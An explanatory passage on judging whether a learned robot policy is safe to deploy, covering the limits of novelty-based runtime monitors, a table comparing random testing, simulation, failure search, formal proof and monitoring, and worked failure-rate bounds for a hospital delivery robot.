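The familiarity of a state doesn't reliably show whether a policy will act safely there. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models*, one policy had to turn a cup upside down in simulation. In 89 of 200 runs under ordinary conditions, the robot never moved from its starting position. This failure didn't occur when the researchers changed the conditions. A monitor that flags unfamiliar states would have missed the failures and might have raised an alarm when the robot was moving normally.

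A monitor that uses the network's own activity may also miss changes that barely affect that activity. If a CoinRun agent barely registers the coin, for example, moving the coin may hardly change the network's activity.

The viewer should stop relying on the demonstrations when the alarm sounds. If it hasn't sounded, predictions from the demonstrations are more reasonable but may still be wrong.

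### What someone could rely on

Suppose a hospital manager has to decide whether the delivery robot may work without supervision. Each method would give her a different kind of information:

| Evidence | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clean random runs | At most about 1% of similar runs fail, with 95% confidence | Which runs, and what happens in other conditions |
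| Simulated runs | Which of several policies is probably better | How often the real robot fails |
| Failure search | Particular situations to avoid | Whether there are others |
| Formal proof | A stated claim holds throughout a stated region | Whether the robot stays in that region, and whether the claim covers what she cares about |
| Runtime monitor | When the current state looks unlike training | Whether the robot is safe when there is no alarm |

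The methods can make up for some of each other's gaps. With 300 clean runs and 5% of use unsampled, the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.95%. If the monitor catches 90% of the unsampled situations in time, and the robot stops harmlessly at every alarm, that limit falls to about 1.45% (0.95% + 0.5%), but the robot will call for help in roughly 5% of deliveries. The 90% comes from situations that somebody thought to stage, and the monitor could miss all the others.

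The manager can also reduce the 5% directly. If the tests took place in quiet corridors, she can keep the robot out of the corridors during visiting hours. She would still know very little about how it behaves in a crowd, but fewer deliveries would depend on that behavior.
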